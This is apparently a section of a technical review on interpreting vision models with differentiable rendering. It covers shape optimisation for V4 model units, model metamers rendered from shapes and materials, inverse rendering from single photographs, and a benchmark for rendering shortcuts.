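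Integrated gradients still need careful interpretation when parameters interact. Suppose the score is the smaller of two numbers, the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues note that their method gives the first number all the credit, while averaging over the order in which the numbers change gives each half. They say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

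For sensitivity across many scenes, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) averages the derivative over the whole parameter range, so the result doesn't depend on one starting point. Averaging magnitudes or squares is safer, because positive and negative values can cancel. For a single scene, the most practical approach is probably to shortlist the parameters with the highest saliency and then sweep each one with an ordinary renderer. Sweeping ten parameters over ten values each takes 100 renders and directly shows any curve or flat region in the response. The shortlist will miss a parameter whose gradient happened to be zero, so it's worth adding a few that seem important for other reasons.

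### Building a shape that excites one unit

Saliency analysis starts from a scene, but there may be no obvious scene to choose when nobody knows what a unit responds to. In *Beyond Pixels*, Pavithra Elumalai and colleagues optimised a three-dimensional shape to find out what units respond to in a model of V4, a mid-level area of the monkey visual system whose neurons respond to features such as curves and textures.

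The model comes from *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023). It passes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels through part of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which computes 1,024 features at each location. For each of 1,244 recorded neurons, the model learned one location and a weighting of the features there that predicts the neuron's response. Each of these predictions is called a unit. A second model in the same paper predicted the neurons' responses 12% better, so the units only approximate the neurons. Elumalai and colleagues tested their shapes only on units, so their findings apply to the model.

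The search starts from a sphere or a flat sheet made of triangles. The camera points straight down at it, a lamp sits near the camera, and the background is plain grey. PyTorch3D, a rasteriser, renders the shape and supplies the gradient of the unit's response. The program rescales each image to the same overall contrast, since the search could otherwise raise the response just by increasing the contrast.

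To keep the surface smooth, the program moves it with radial basis functions, smooth bumps that each pull on the surface around a control point. Vertex $v$ moves by

$$\Delta v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v - c_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

where $c_k$ is a control point, $\delta_k$ is the direction and size of its pull, and $\sigma_k$ is how far the pull reaches. The search adjusts $\delta_k$ and $\sigma_k$. With $\sigma_k = 0.1$, a vertex at the control point moves by the full $\delta_k$, one at a distance of 0.1 moves by 61% of it, one at 0.2 by 14% and one at 0.3 by 1%.

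Elumalai and colleagues used every vertex as a control point. The search therefore has four numbers per vertex, one more than if it moved the vertices directly, and with a small enough $\sigma_k$ each vertex could still move almost alone. So the bumps encourage smooth shapes without guaranteeing them. Four penalties, called regularisers, provide the rest of the control:

$$\mathcal{L} = -f(I) + \lambda_{\text{lap}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{lap}} + \lambda_{\text{edge}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}} + \lambda_{\text{area}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{area}} + \lambda_{\text{arap}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{arap}}$$

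Here $f(I)$ is the unit's response, which the search raises by lowering $\mathcal{L}$.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lap}}$ penalises a vertex for lying far from the average position of its neighbours, which discourages spikes.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}$ penalises differences in length between the triangles' edges.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{area}}$ penalises differences in area, so that no triangle collapses into a sliver.
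- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{arap}}$ penalises edges for turning away from their original direction but lets them stretch.

A grid search set the four weights. The last penalty discourages tilting any part of the surface, so if a result resembles the starting sphere, the resemblance may come from the penalty rather than the unit. Starting the shape search from both a sphere and a sheet helps distinguish the two, because a feature that appears in both results is more likely to come from the unit.

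### Tests with known answers

Elumalai and colleagues first tested the method on problems with known solutions. When the target was the shape itself, the deformation turned a sphere into a rabbit and a torus into a teapot, so the bumps can represent fairly complex objects.

They then simulated two kinds of neuron from an earlier stage of the visual system. A simple cell responds most to a patch of light and dark stripes, called a Gabor pattern, with each stripe in a fixed place. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever they fall within the patch. The search could produce stripes only by folding the grey surface into ridges that catch the light on one side. From either starting shape, the response approached its maximum of 1, and the rendered images matched the stripes. For the complex cell, different random starts led to stripes in different places, so repeated searches can reveal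 a change that the cell ignores.

These are good tests of the optimisation, but both simulated cells prefer a flat pattern. They would respond as strongly to stripes printed on paper as to ridges, so recovering the pattern doesn't show that the method could identify a cell that prefers real depth. A harder test would be a simulated cell that responds to a ridge under several different lights but not to a picture of one.

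### Lower responses than pixel images

For the V4 units, Elumalai and colleagues compared their rendered shapes with images from Pierzchlewicz and colleagues' method, which steers a diffusion model towards pictures that excite a unit. The shapes looked much like these pixel-optimised images but produced lower responses. Optimising the shapes directly still had an advantage, because converting the pixel-optimised images into shapes with VGGT, a network that estimates 3D structure from pictures, produced no meaningful geometry.

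The diffusion images are a demanding comparison because, for this model, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found that they excited the units about as strongly as images from an ordinary search over pixels, with average responses of 11.76 and 11.43. Elumalai and colleagues attribute the lower responses to their shapes to missing texture, since the surface is plain grey and V4 neurons are thought to respond to both texture and shape. That is plausible, but the four penalties also limit the response, and so does any search that stops at a local maximum. Removing the penalties one at a time would show how much each contributes.

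Painting textures on the finished shapes would test the explanation more directly. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning approaches* (2025) designed such a comparison for another model of V4. It wraps five classes of texture around three-dimensional shapes and keeps the poses, camera and background the same. As a control, it shows the same texture flat, cut to the object's outline. If texture explains the gap, adding it to a shape should raise responses. The flat control tests whether the unit needs the three-dimensional shape.

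Elumalai and colleagues also hand-picked units whose pixel-optimised images already looked geometric. This is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but we can't tell from the results how many V4 units respond to shape. Units that prefer fur or a fine grid would probably have responded much more weakly to a plain grey surface.

### Varying pose and light for unit 521

Once the shape is finished, the experimenter can change one physical property at a time, as in the earlier sweeps. Elumalai and colleagues did this for unit 521, whose preferred shape has a curved surface. The unit kept responding when they rotated the shape moderately, both horizontally and vertically. They then fixed the pose and moved the lamp over a half dome in front of the shape. The unit responded most when the lamp was nearly in front, slightly towards the upper right.

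The curve remained visible under almost every light, but the unit responded strongly only to some of the resulting shading patterns. Its response therefore depends on how the light falls on the curve.

The preference for frontal light, however, may come from the search, which optimised the shape with the lamp near the camera. Moving the lamp anywhere else was therefore likely to lower the response, as was turning the shape away from its original pose. The shift towards the upper right is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence about the unit.

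Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, avoided this bias by recording from V4 neurons with a fixed set of eight shapes, each lit from above, below, left and right. The neurons were broadly selective for both shape and light direction, and these selectivities were correlated, but there was no single preferred light direction. Unit 521's dependence on a combination of shape and light fits these recordings. Its frontal preference could be tested by optimising a new shape for each lamp position and comparing the highest responses. If frontal light still produced the strongest response, the preference would be a property of the unit rather than of the one shape.

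## Finding different scenes that a model treats as the same

An experimenter can also search for changes to a scene that leave a model's response the same. Suppose a dragon and a lumpy ball produce the same activations at some layer of a classifier. The classifier computes its answer from those activations, so it must give the same answer for both shapes. Researchers call such inputs model metamers. The term comes from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they stimulate the eye's colour receptors in the same way.

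For example, a second lamp in the two-pixel picture might brighten the seat by 0.1 and the wall by 0.3 per unit of power. With the same classifier as before, each unit of power changes the score by 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = 0, so turning this lamp up changes the picture but not the score.

Two scenes can also match for a reason that has nothing to do with the model. If they produce the same image, as a pale surface under a weak lamp and a dark one under a strong lamp can, every vision model computes the same activations for both. A match between the scenes $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is evidence about the model only if the images differ:

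$$F(R(\theta)) = F(R(\theta')) \quad \text{while} \quad R(\theta) \neq R(\theta')$$

A collection of metamers can also show what a model responds to. *MAME*, a paper on finding metamers with feedback from human viewers, points out that inputs that produce the same output must share something the system is sensitive to. If many shapes match the dragon and all of them have spikes, the layer probably responds to spikes.

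### Metamers made from pixels

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers by starting from random noise and adjusting it until a network's activations matched those for a natural image or sound. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the method to many more networks. With $A$ for the activations that a photograph produces at one layer and $A'$ for those of the adjusted noise, they minimised

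$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

over 24,000 steps of gradient descent on the pixels. Because such a search never reaches an exact match, each result had to meet two conditions. Its activations had to match the photograph's better than those of any of a million random pairs of training images matched each other, on three different measures. The network also had to give it the same label as the photograph.

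Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory test of the same task, people had recognised 88.8% of natural images. For all ten standard image classifiers, people recognised fewer metamers made from later layers, and for the last layers they did little better than guessing. Many of those metamers looked like noise, although the classifiers still labelled them correctly.

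The existence of such images is unsurprising, because matching ResNet-50's second-to-last layer puts only 2,048 conditions on 150,528 pixel values. People also ignore many differences between images, such as the exact position of every hair on a bear. If a network were insensitive only to differences that people also ignore, its metamers of a bear photo would still look like bears.

Several changes to the training made little or no difference. Networks trained without labels had equally unrecognisable metamers in their last layers. So did networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in other styles so that an object's texture no longer indicates its category. Adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier to recognise, although they were still harder to recognise than photographs. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also helped, but less.

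Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Most of the metamers that people failed to recognise were also unrecognisable to other networks. Each network therefore ignores many differences that other networks detect and that the task doesn't require it to ignore. Boehm, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, found further evidence by matching one image to several networks, switching between them every few steps. With a suitable search, the resulting images were recognisable even when matched at late layers, while metamers of single networks still were not.

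When a network treats a noise image and a photograph of a bear as the same, the match doesn't show which physical differences the network ignores, because the two images differ in shape, texture, lighting and everything else. To find that out, the experimenter has to change one property at a time.

### Freeing one property of the scene

Beilharz and Wallis do this with a differentiable renderer. Their method, MRD (short for "metamers rendered differentiably"), has five steps:

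1. Build a target scene, render it from several cameras and record the network's activations for each image.
2. Replace one property of the scene, for example by putting a sphere in place of the dragon, and keep everything else the same.
3. Render the new scene from the same cameras and measure how far the network's activations are from the recorded ones.
4. Carry the gradient of that mismatch back through the network and the renderer, and use it to adjust the freed property.
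5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if there is no improvement for 50 rounds.

With $\theta_s$ for the freed parameters, $\theta_r$ for the rest and $\theta^*$ for the target scene, the search looks for

$$\min_{\theta_s} \sum_{v} \ell\Big(F\big(R_v(\theta_s, \theta_r)\big),\; F\big(R_v(\theta^*)\big)\Big)$$

where $R_v$ renders the view from camera $v$ and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The network's weights stay fixed.

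Beilharz and Wallis tested six networks:

- ResNet-50, matched at its second-to-last layer.
- ResNet-50-SIN, the same network trained on Stylized ImageNet to make it rely more on shape.
- VGG, an older classifier.
- LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. It compares VGG activations, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity.
- CLIP, which matches images with text.
- DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

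In the shape experiments, the search started from a sphere with 16,000 vertices and adjusted their positions. The targets were a dragon, a lion statue, a dog and Suzanne, the monkey's head that comes with Blender. Each target was matte and untextured, and floated in one of three surroundings, which also lit it. Twenty-five cameras were spread around the object, or eight for Suzanne. Beilharz and Wallis used the smoothed steps of the Large Steps method, along with path replay with projective sampling, and subdivided the mesh at set rounds so it could form finer details. The experiments ran on one RTX 4090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

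Worchel and colleagues found that Mitsuba 3's replay methods can leave out part of the derivative when a surface moves. This probably matters little here because the light comes from distant surroundings. A point on the dragon therefore receives nearly the same light from a given direction after a small move. The omission would affect only light reflected from one part of the object to another.

In the material experiments, an object stood on a checkerboard with one set of surroundings and four cameras. The target materials were brushed metal, a coating called aurora, a diffuse (matte) material and a translucent one. The search adjusted a colour texture and settings such as roughness, metalness and transmission in the Principled BSDF, a general-purpose material model. The replay methods couldn't compute gradients for the settings that let light through a material, so these experiments used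 an ordinary path tracer and needed an RTX 6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory.

More cameras make a match harder to find. One view of the dragon puts 2,048 conditions on the 48,000 vertex coordinates, so many shapes could satisfy them exactly. Twenty-five views put 51,200 conditions on them. These conditions overlap a lot because neighbouring views look alike, but a shape that matches from 25 directions is still a much stronger result than one that matches only from the front. Matching Suzanne from eight views and matching the dragon from 25 are therefore not equally difficult.

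### Deciding what counts as a match

Beilharz and Wallis compare activations by their cosine similarity. With $a$ for the target's activations and $a'$ for the reconstruction's,

$$\operatorname{sim}(a, a') = \frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert a' \rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For LPIPS, they use its own similarity score instead.

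Cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the activations, so two scenes can have a similarity of 1 and still get different outputs from a classifier. Suppose the last layer has no bias and, given activations $a$, produces logits for two classes that differ by 1. The more likely class then has a probability of 73%. Doubling every activation keeps the cosine similarity with $a$ at exactly 1 but raises that probability to 88%.

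To set the similarity threshold, Beilharz and Wallis repeat each search with a loss that compares pixels instead of activations. During this baseline run, they record how similar the network's activations are to the target's. The highest value becomes the threshold for that combination of network and scene. A reconstruction guided by the network counts as a metamer if its similarity reaches the threshold.

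This is a reasonable way to allow for imperfect rendering, because even a very good reconstruction has some noise and small errors that might make a fixed requirement of 0.999 impossible to meet. But it also makes the result depend on how well the pixel search did.

### Materials

The table gives the highest similarity reached under the network's guidance, followed by the threshold from the pixel search. An asterisk marks a failure.

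| Network | Aurora | Brushed metal | Diffuse | Translucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.969 / 0.958 | 0.920 / 0.891 | 0.884 / 0.851 | 0.831 / 0.810 |
| VGG | 0.932 / 0.910 | 0.842 / 0.771 | 0.793 / 0.690 | 0.635 / 0.600 |
| DINOv2 | 0.955 / 0.914 | 0.811 / 0.784 | 0.795 / 0.790 | 0.771 / 0.710 |
| CLIP | 0.883 / 0.848 | 0.756 / 0.731 | 0.738 / 0.758* | 0.706 / 0.653 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.993 / 0.993* | 0.976 / 0.977* | 0.965 / 0.968* | 0.973 / 0.956 |
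| ResNet-50-SIN | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 0.998 |

By this criterion, 20 of the 24 searches found a metamer and four failed. The paper's text lists 21 metamers and four failures, which adds up to 25, but six networks and four materials give only 24 searches.

Whether a pair passes depends heavily on the baseline. VGG's translucent material passes with a cosine similarity of 0.635 because the pixel search reached only 0.600, while ResNet-50's aurora fails at 0.993. If the two activation lists in a pair have equal length, the difference between them is $\sqrt{2(1 - \operatorname{sim})}$ times that length, which is 85% for VGG and 12% for ResNet-50. It is hard to call the VGG pair "the same activation" in any ordinary sense.

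A search that directly raises the similarity has an advantage over one that matches pixels and raises the similarity only as a side effect. The first search may therefore pass the threshold only because of this advantage.

The count is also sensitive to tiny differences. ResNet-50 failed three times, each by 0.003 or less, and ResNet-50-SIN passed four times, each by less than 0.001. Allowing a shortfall of 0.003 would raise the number of metamers from 20 to 23, while requiring a lead of more than 0.003 would lower it to 16. Repeating each search with several random seeds would show whether such small margins persist.

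The paper's description of individual cases doesn't always match its results table either. For brushed metal, ResNet-50 reaches its threshold early in the text and VGG stays a little below its own, but in the table VGG passes by 0.071 and ResNet-50 fails by 0.001.

A larger difficulty is interpreting a material metamer. Beilharz and Wallis point out that the Principled BSDF has no settings that correspond one to one with the target materials' settings, so any match is metameric by definition. They also judge that the reconstructions look reasonable, with highlights and streaks much like those of the real brushed metal. If the images are nearly the same, the match comes from the renderer's ability to produce one appearance in two ways. The match then shows that the network's activations contain enough information about the material to guide a search back to its appearance. This is evidence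 that the network is sensitive to the material, whereas a metamer usually suggests that a network is insensitive to a difference.

### Shapes

Only 15 of the 72 shape searches, which covered four shapes, three surroundings and six networks, found a metamer. Of these, 14 came from the 24 searches on LPIPS and VGG, and one came from the 48 searches on the other four networks. (The paper's text gives 56 failures, but its table lists 57, which is consistent with 15 successes in 72 searches.)

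The pictures are more informative than the counts. For the dragon in the Hallstatt surroundings, the search guided by LPIPS produced a shape that Beilharz and Wallis couldn't distinguish by eye from the pixel search's result. They call this case a metamer in the text but list it as a failure in the table. For the dragon in the garden surroundings, the search guided by ResNet-50 produced a spiky blob that doesn't look like a dragon. The blob fell just short of ResNet-50's threshold, so it isn't a metamer by their definition. But shape searches with ResNet-50 often reached similarities above 0.97, and Beilharz and Wallis conclude that the model treats a very wide range of shapes as equivalent.

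The labels can therefore mislead a reader who takes "metamer" to mean that the network ignores shape. The LPIPS dragon looks like the target, so LPIPS evidently preserves a lot of information about shape. The ResNet-50 blob counts as a failure, but it looks nothing like the target, so it is much better evidence of a network ignoring shape. Interpreting any of the 72 results requires knowing both how close the activations are and how different the shapes are. Reporting a distance between the two surfaces next to each similarity would measure the difference in shape without relying on visual judgment.

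LPIPS also had the advantage of comparing activations from several VGG layers, including early ones, while the ResNet-50 search used only the second-to-last layer. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from early layers resemble the original image in nearly every network, so this advantage has little to do with which network is better. Running MRD on an early layer of ResNet-50 would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of layer.

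Beilharz and Wallis expected ResNet-50-SIN to reconstruct shapes better than ResNet-50, because its training makes it rely more on shape. They found no sign of this in the numbers of metamers. This fits the earlier finding that training on Stylized ImageNet doesn't make pixel metamers more recognisable, but ResNet-50-SIN's similarities are all so close to 1 that an improvement would be hard to detect.

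### Why materials were easier

Beilharz and Wallis suggest several reasons for the better results with materials. A material has fewer degrees of freedom than a shape. Changing its roughness alters shading smoothly across the whole object, whereas moving a vertex affects only a small area and can suddenly hide or reveal another part of the surface. They also cite evidence that vision networks represent texture more explicitly than shape.

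Only the last of these explanations is about the networks. The others are about the difficulty of the search and would apply even to a network that represented shape and material equally well. The material search also started with most of each image correct, because the right object was already in the right place, while the shape search had to turn a sphere into a dragon. The difference between 20 out of 24 and 15 out of 72 is therefore poor evidence that networks are more sensitive to materials than to shapes.

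### A sensitive network or a stuck search

A failed search leaves open whether a different shape could produce activations close enough to the target's, so it doesn't show that the network is sensitive. When the search is over shapes, a solution always exists, because the dragon itself has a similarity of 1 and the mesh can come close to its shape. Any search that ends below the threshold has therefore missed a better solution.

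The baseline pixel search starts from the same sphere, uses the same renderer and reaches a faithful dragon, so poor gradients from the renderer don't explain the failures. In the run that Beilharz and Wallis show, every network's similarity to the target rose quickly and then levelled off as the pixel search turned the sphere into the target shape. There is therefore a route from the sphere to the dragon along which the similarity mostly rises, but the search guided by the network took a different one. This suggests that many of the failures come from the search.

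The settings may have contributed, because Beilharz and Wallis chose the learning rate, the smoothing and the rounds for subdividing the mesh on the baseline run. These settings suit a pixel loss but may not suit a loss on activations. A network's structure can also stop a search, because units that output zero for negative inputs pass no gradient for those inputs. Feather and colleagues found it hard to match layers of these units when starting from a noise image, and solved this by setting the derivative to 1 everywhere in the layer they wanted to match.

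A search could avoid the question of whether it can reach the target by starting there. Let the shape move away from the dragon while the activations stay close:

$$\max_{\theta_s}\; d(\theta_s, \theta_s^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sim}\big(a(\theta_s), a(\theta_s^*)\big) \geq s$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two surfaces and $s$ is the required similarity. The first shape satisfies the condition by construction, and the search needs only a small random change to start. Every later shape that still satisfies the condition is a metamer, so even a search that gets stuck returns a valid answer, although it may underestimate how far the shape could move. Comparing the final distances for the dragon's outline and its fine scales would also show which parts of the shape the network ignores.

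### What random objects can settle

Whether a similarity of 0.97 is high depends on how similar unrelated objects are to the target. For LPIPS and the dragon in the Hallstatt surroundings, Beilharz and Wallis compared the target with 1,000 random objects, with reconstructions from several random seeds and with the baseline. The random objects had clearly lower similarities than the reconstructions, which clustered close to the baseline.

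For that scene, the control shows that LPIPS doesn't give high similarities to just any object, and that the result doesn't depend much on the random seed. It doesn't show whether the network is sensitive or the search got stuck, because all the seeds could have got stuck in the same place. The findings also don't carry over to the other networks, and the results for ResNet-50-SIN are a strong reason for doubt. With that network, the similarity for the dog in the Hallstatt surroundings peaked at 0.998 in the first round of the search, when the shape was still almost a sphere, so a score of 0.998 is almost no evidence about shape.

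The claim about ResNet-50 and the spiky blob needs the same control. Suppose that random objects have an average similarity of 0.95 to the dragon and that the baseline reaches 0.99. A blob at 0.97 would then have covered only half of the distance between them:

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.95}{0.99 - 0.95} = 0.5$$

If random objects average 0.5 instead, the same blob has covered 96% of the distance, and the claim is much stronger. Beilharz and Wallis don't report the average for random objects on ResNet-50.

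The missing controls would require little computation and no derivatives. Rendering a thousand objects in three surroundings from 25 cameras would produce 75,000 images and take about two hours at 0.1 seconds each. The same images could be used for all six networks. Suzanne's eight cameras would add another 24,000 renders.

Comparing labels takes even less computation. Feather and colleagues required a metamer to have the same label as the original, but MRD's criterion does not. Running ResNet-50's last layer on the dragon and the blob would show whether the remaining difference in activations changes the predicted label. If other classifiers label the blob differently from the dragon, the match is probably peculiar to ResNet-50.

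### Whether the whole set of views matches

Beilharz and Wallis also check whether a reconstruction preserves the relations between views. For every pair of cameras, they compute the similarity between the activations for the two views of the target, then do the same for the reconstruction. They compare the two lists of similarities using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. This is a form of representational similarity analysis, a technique neuroscientists use to compare brains with models.

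For the ResNet-50 blob in the garden, the correlation was 0.67 and statistically significant, so moving the camera around the blob changes the activations in much the same pattern as moving it around the dragon. But both shapes stand in front of the same background, which changes in the same way in both scenes when the camera moves. This alone could produce a high correlation, so the result is not good evidence that ResNet-50 represents the two shapes alike.

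The significance tests are weak support. Twenty-five cameras make 300 pairs, but each camera appears in 24 of them, so the pairs aren't independent and the test overstates the certainty. The material experiments use four cameras, which make only six pairs, so even strong agreement can miss significance. Comparing two orderings of six pairs involves 15 comparisons, and if 13 of them agree, the correlation is 11/15, or 0.733, with a p-value of 0.056. DINOv2 had this correlation for aurora, which the paper lists as not significant. A non-significant result for a material therefore doesn't show that the relations between views differ.

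### Backgrounds, viewpoints and unfamiliar images

Beilharz and Wallis name the unmasked background as a limitation because it may help the search find the object's outline. The background also raises the similarity for any shape, including the sphere that almost matched the dog, because most of it is identical in the target and the reconstruction. Giving the network images with a plain grey background, while still using the surroundings to light the object, would remove both problems.

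The viewpoints are also a concern, because some cameras looked at the object from below, while ImageNet photographs mostly show objects from above or from the side. Alcorn and colleagues found that unusual poses alone can cause a classifier to fail. So if ResNet-50 treats a blob seen from below as similar to a dragon, this may not show much about how it distinguishes shapes in ordinary views. Renderings of floating grey objects are also unlike the images these networks were trained on. Beilharz and Wallis suggest fine-tuning the networks on them, but that would mean explaining a different model, as would replacing the network with a robust one. Using ordinary viewpoints and realistic materials would make the renderings more like the training images without changing the network.

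They also speculate about what a human-like network would produce. Someone asked to imagine a dragon could picture any of many shapes that other people would call a dragon. If a network represented dragons that way, MRD might produce a family of different but recognisable dragons. One interpretation of the blobs is that no such network exists yet, but this goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from six networks and a search that often seems to get stuck. None of the six had adversarial training, which made pixel metamers clearly more recognisable in the experiments of Feather and colleagues.

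An adversarially trained ResNet-50 would therefore be an obvious network to try next, but recognisable results would need careful interpretation. Feather and colleagues avoided smoothness penalties in their main experiments because such penalties can make an image look natural whatever the network has learned. MRD restricts the search much more, since every candidate is a smooth, solid object under real lighting. A recognisable dragon could owe some of its appearance to these restrictions. If MRD produced an unrecognisable blob despite them, with closely matching activations, the same label and a plain background, that would be strong evidence that the network ignores much of an object's shape.

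## Working from real images instead of synthetic scenes

The experiments with dragons and dining rooms started from a scene file that listed every surface and lamp. Someone who wants to know why a classifier mislabelled a photograph usually has only the photograph. To explain the mistake with scene parameters, they first have to estimate those parameters by inverse rendering, and any error in the estimate carries over into the explanation. *Materialist* (2025) is an inverse rendering method that estimates materials and lighting from a single photograph by combining a neural network's predictions with a differentiable renderer.

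### Why one photograph fits many scenes

The brightness of a matte surface is roughly its reflectance $\rho$ times the light $E$ that reaches it. A surface with reflectance 0.8 under a light of 0.5 has a brightness of 0.4, and so does one with reflectance 0.4 under a light of 1.0. Both scenes would produce the same photograph, so a longer search or a better optimiser can't determine which is correct. *Spec-Gloss Surfels and Normal-Diffuse Priors for Relightable Glossy Objects* (2025) calls inverse rendering ill-posed for this reason.

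Indirect light provides some evidence for distinguishing surface reflectance from lamp brightness. If a program halves every reflectance and doubles the brightness of every lamp, light that has reflected once stays the same, but light that has reflected twice is halved. Corners are therefore brighter relative to open walls in a pale room than in a dark one. Using this difference requires a renderer that simulates indirect light, such as a path tracer. For a single object outdoors, there may be too little indirect light to help.

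### How a wrong scene produces a false explanation

Suppose the true surface reflects 0.8 under a light of 0.5, but inverse rendering returns 0.4 and 1.0. The classifier's score rises by 3 per unit of brightness at this pixel. By the chain rule, it rises by $3E$ per unit of reflectance and by $3\rho$ per unit of light:

| | True scene | Estimated scene |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the pixel | 0.4 | 0.4 |
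| Change in score per unit of reflectance | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Change in score per unit of light | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Change in score if the surface became perfectly white | +0.3 | +1.8 |

The gradient is larger for light than for reflectance in the true scene, but smaller in the estimated scene. The predicted effect of painting the surface white is also six times too large, because the true surface was already nearly white.

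Weighting each gradient by the parameter's current value avoids this particular error and gives $3\rho E = 1.2$ for both parameters in both scenes. However, this weighting can't show whether paint or light matters more, since the two always get the same number.

Inverse rendering can also attribute an effect to the wrong object. A program might record the shadow of a chair leg as a dark stripe painted on the floor. If the classifier responds to the shadow, the explanation will be the stripe's colour, and moving the lamp in the estimated scene won't move the stripe. *GAINS* (2025), which reconstructs scenes from a few views, describes how, without extra constraints, lighting effects end up in the albedo, the surface's own colour.

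These examples show possible errors but not how often they occur. One could test this by photographing scenes whose materials and lamps have been measured, then comparing explanations based on the estimated scene parameters with those based on the measured ones. *GLOW* (2025) already provides measured albedo for several real scenes, including a coffee table and a window sill.

### More pictures and prior knowledge

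Extra views don't show how light or dark a matte surface itself is, because it looks equally bright from every direction. Twenty-five photographs would all give the same brightness value, 0.4. Extra views do help with shape and with shiny surfaces, whose highlights move with the camera.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Image GANs Meet Differentiable Rendering for Inverse Graphics*, trained a network to estimate a car's shape and texture from one picture. When they stopped requiring the estimates to agree across views of the same car, they got worse, especially for parts the input picture didn't show. The researchers also compared their network with one trained on single photographs. On test photographs, the single-photograph network's outlines overlapped slightly better with the real ones (0.80 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect). But people who saw the reconstructions from six directions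 preferred those from the researchers' network in 57.5% of cases and those from the single-photograph network in 25.9%. A close match to the input picture is therefore weak evidence that the estimated shape and texture are right.

Changing the light can help separate reflectance from illumination when extra views can't. If the user adds a lamp that contributes a known 0.5 units of light, the surface with reflectance 0.8 brightens from 0.4 to 0.8, while the one with reflectance 0.4 brightens from 0.4 to 0.6. Dividing the increase by 0.5 gives the reflectance. *GLOW* uses many photographs taken with a light that moves with the camera, and its albedo estimates were clearly more accurate than those of methods that rely on natural light. Changing the light is only possible if the user can go back to the scene.

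For an existing photograph, the missing information has to come from prior knowledge. A user can restrict the lighting to plausible patterns, restrict materials to common ones, or start from a network's estimates of depth and surface orientation. *GAINS* pulls the albedo towards a network's estimates and gradually weakens the pull, so the captured images matter more later in the optimization. In *InvRGB+L* (2025), which combines camera images with laser scans, a prior from a diffusion model reduced the confusion between shadows and albedo. But the diffusion model's estimates varied from frame to frame, so they weren't reliable enough to use alone.

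Prior knowledge can introduce errors too. *Diffusion-Based Material Regularization for Physics-Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) points out that a penalty on the albedo can favor darkening every surface and making the lamps brighter to compensate, which is the mistake in the table. To prevent this, the paper applies the penalty to the logarithm of the albedo. Since $\log(c\rho) = \log c + \log\rho$, multiplying the albedo of a whole region by $c$ adds the same constant everywhere in the region, and the constant cancels when the program subtracts the region's average. Darkening the region then no longer lowers the penalty, although the correct brightness is still unknown.

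A sensible precaution is to compute the explanation for several scenes that fit the photograph equally well and keep only the findings that hold in all of them. In the example, more light raises the score in both scenes, but light has a larger gradient than reflectance in only one.

### When the render differs from the photograph

A render with accurate scene parameters may still lack the photograph's dust, scratches and lens blur, and the classifier may respond to their absence. Beilharz and Wallis had a similar concern about their floating grey objects, which were unlike the networks' training images. Zhang and colleagues found a gap even between photographs and a GAN's realistic pictures. The network trained on photographs reached an overlap of 0.81 on the GAN's pictures, compared with 0.95 for the network trained on GAN pictures.

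The user can start by running the classifier on both the photograph and its render. If "folding chair" gets a probability of 0.9 for the photograph and 0.3 for the render, an explanation of the render probably doesn't apply to the photograph. One way to keep the photograph's detail is to render the scene before and after the change and add only the difference:

$$I' = I + R(\theta') - R(\theta)$$

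Errors that are the same in both renders cancel, but errors in the estimated materials and lights don't always. In the earlier example, painting the surface white would add 0.6 to the pixel instead of the correct 0.1.

*Seeing vs. Knowing* (2026) trains a network to edit a photograph using a 3D description. In some training examples, the two deliberately conflict, and the correct result follows the description for surfaces hidden in the photograph but keeps the photograph's appearance for visible surfaces where the description contains reconstruction errors. This makes the editor less sensitive to errors in inverse rendering, but a learned editor may also make unrequested changes, as other learned generators do.

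### A test for rendering shortcuts

A model can also respond to traces of how an image was made. For example, a network that seems to detect missing shadows may only detect the faint edges left where shadows were removed. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test for such shortcuts.

The dataset contains 5,500 images rendered with Mitsuba 3, grouped into 500 families of 11. Each family has one physically correct image and ten that each contain a different physical violation, such as a missing shadow, a floating object or a mirror that reflects the wrong object. The model has to decide whether the image contains a violation, name its type, draw a box around the affected region and explain the problem.

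Of the 500 families, 300 are for training, 50 for choosing settings and 150 for three tests of 50 families each:

- The standard test uses new scenes of the same kind as in training.
- The appearance test uses new shapes, materials and lighting.
- The construction test, which Esfahani and colleagues call the intervention shift, produces the same types of violation by a method that the model didn't see in training. For instance, a shadow can point the wrong way because the program moved the light or because it copied the shadow from another render.

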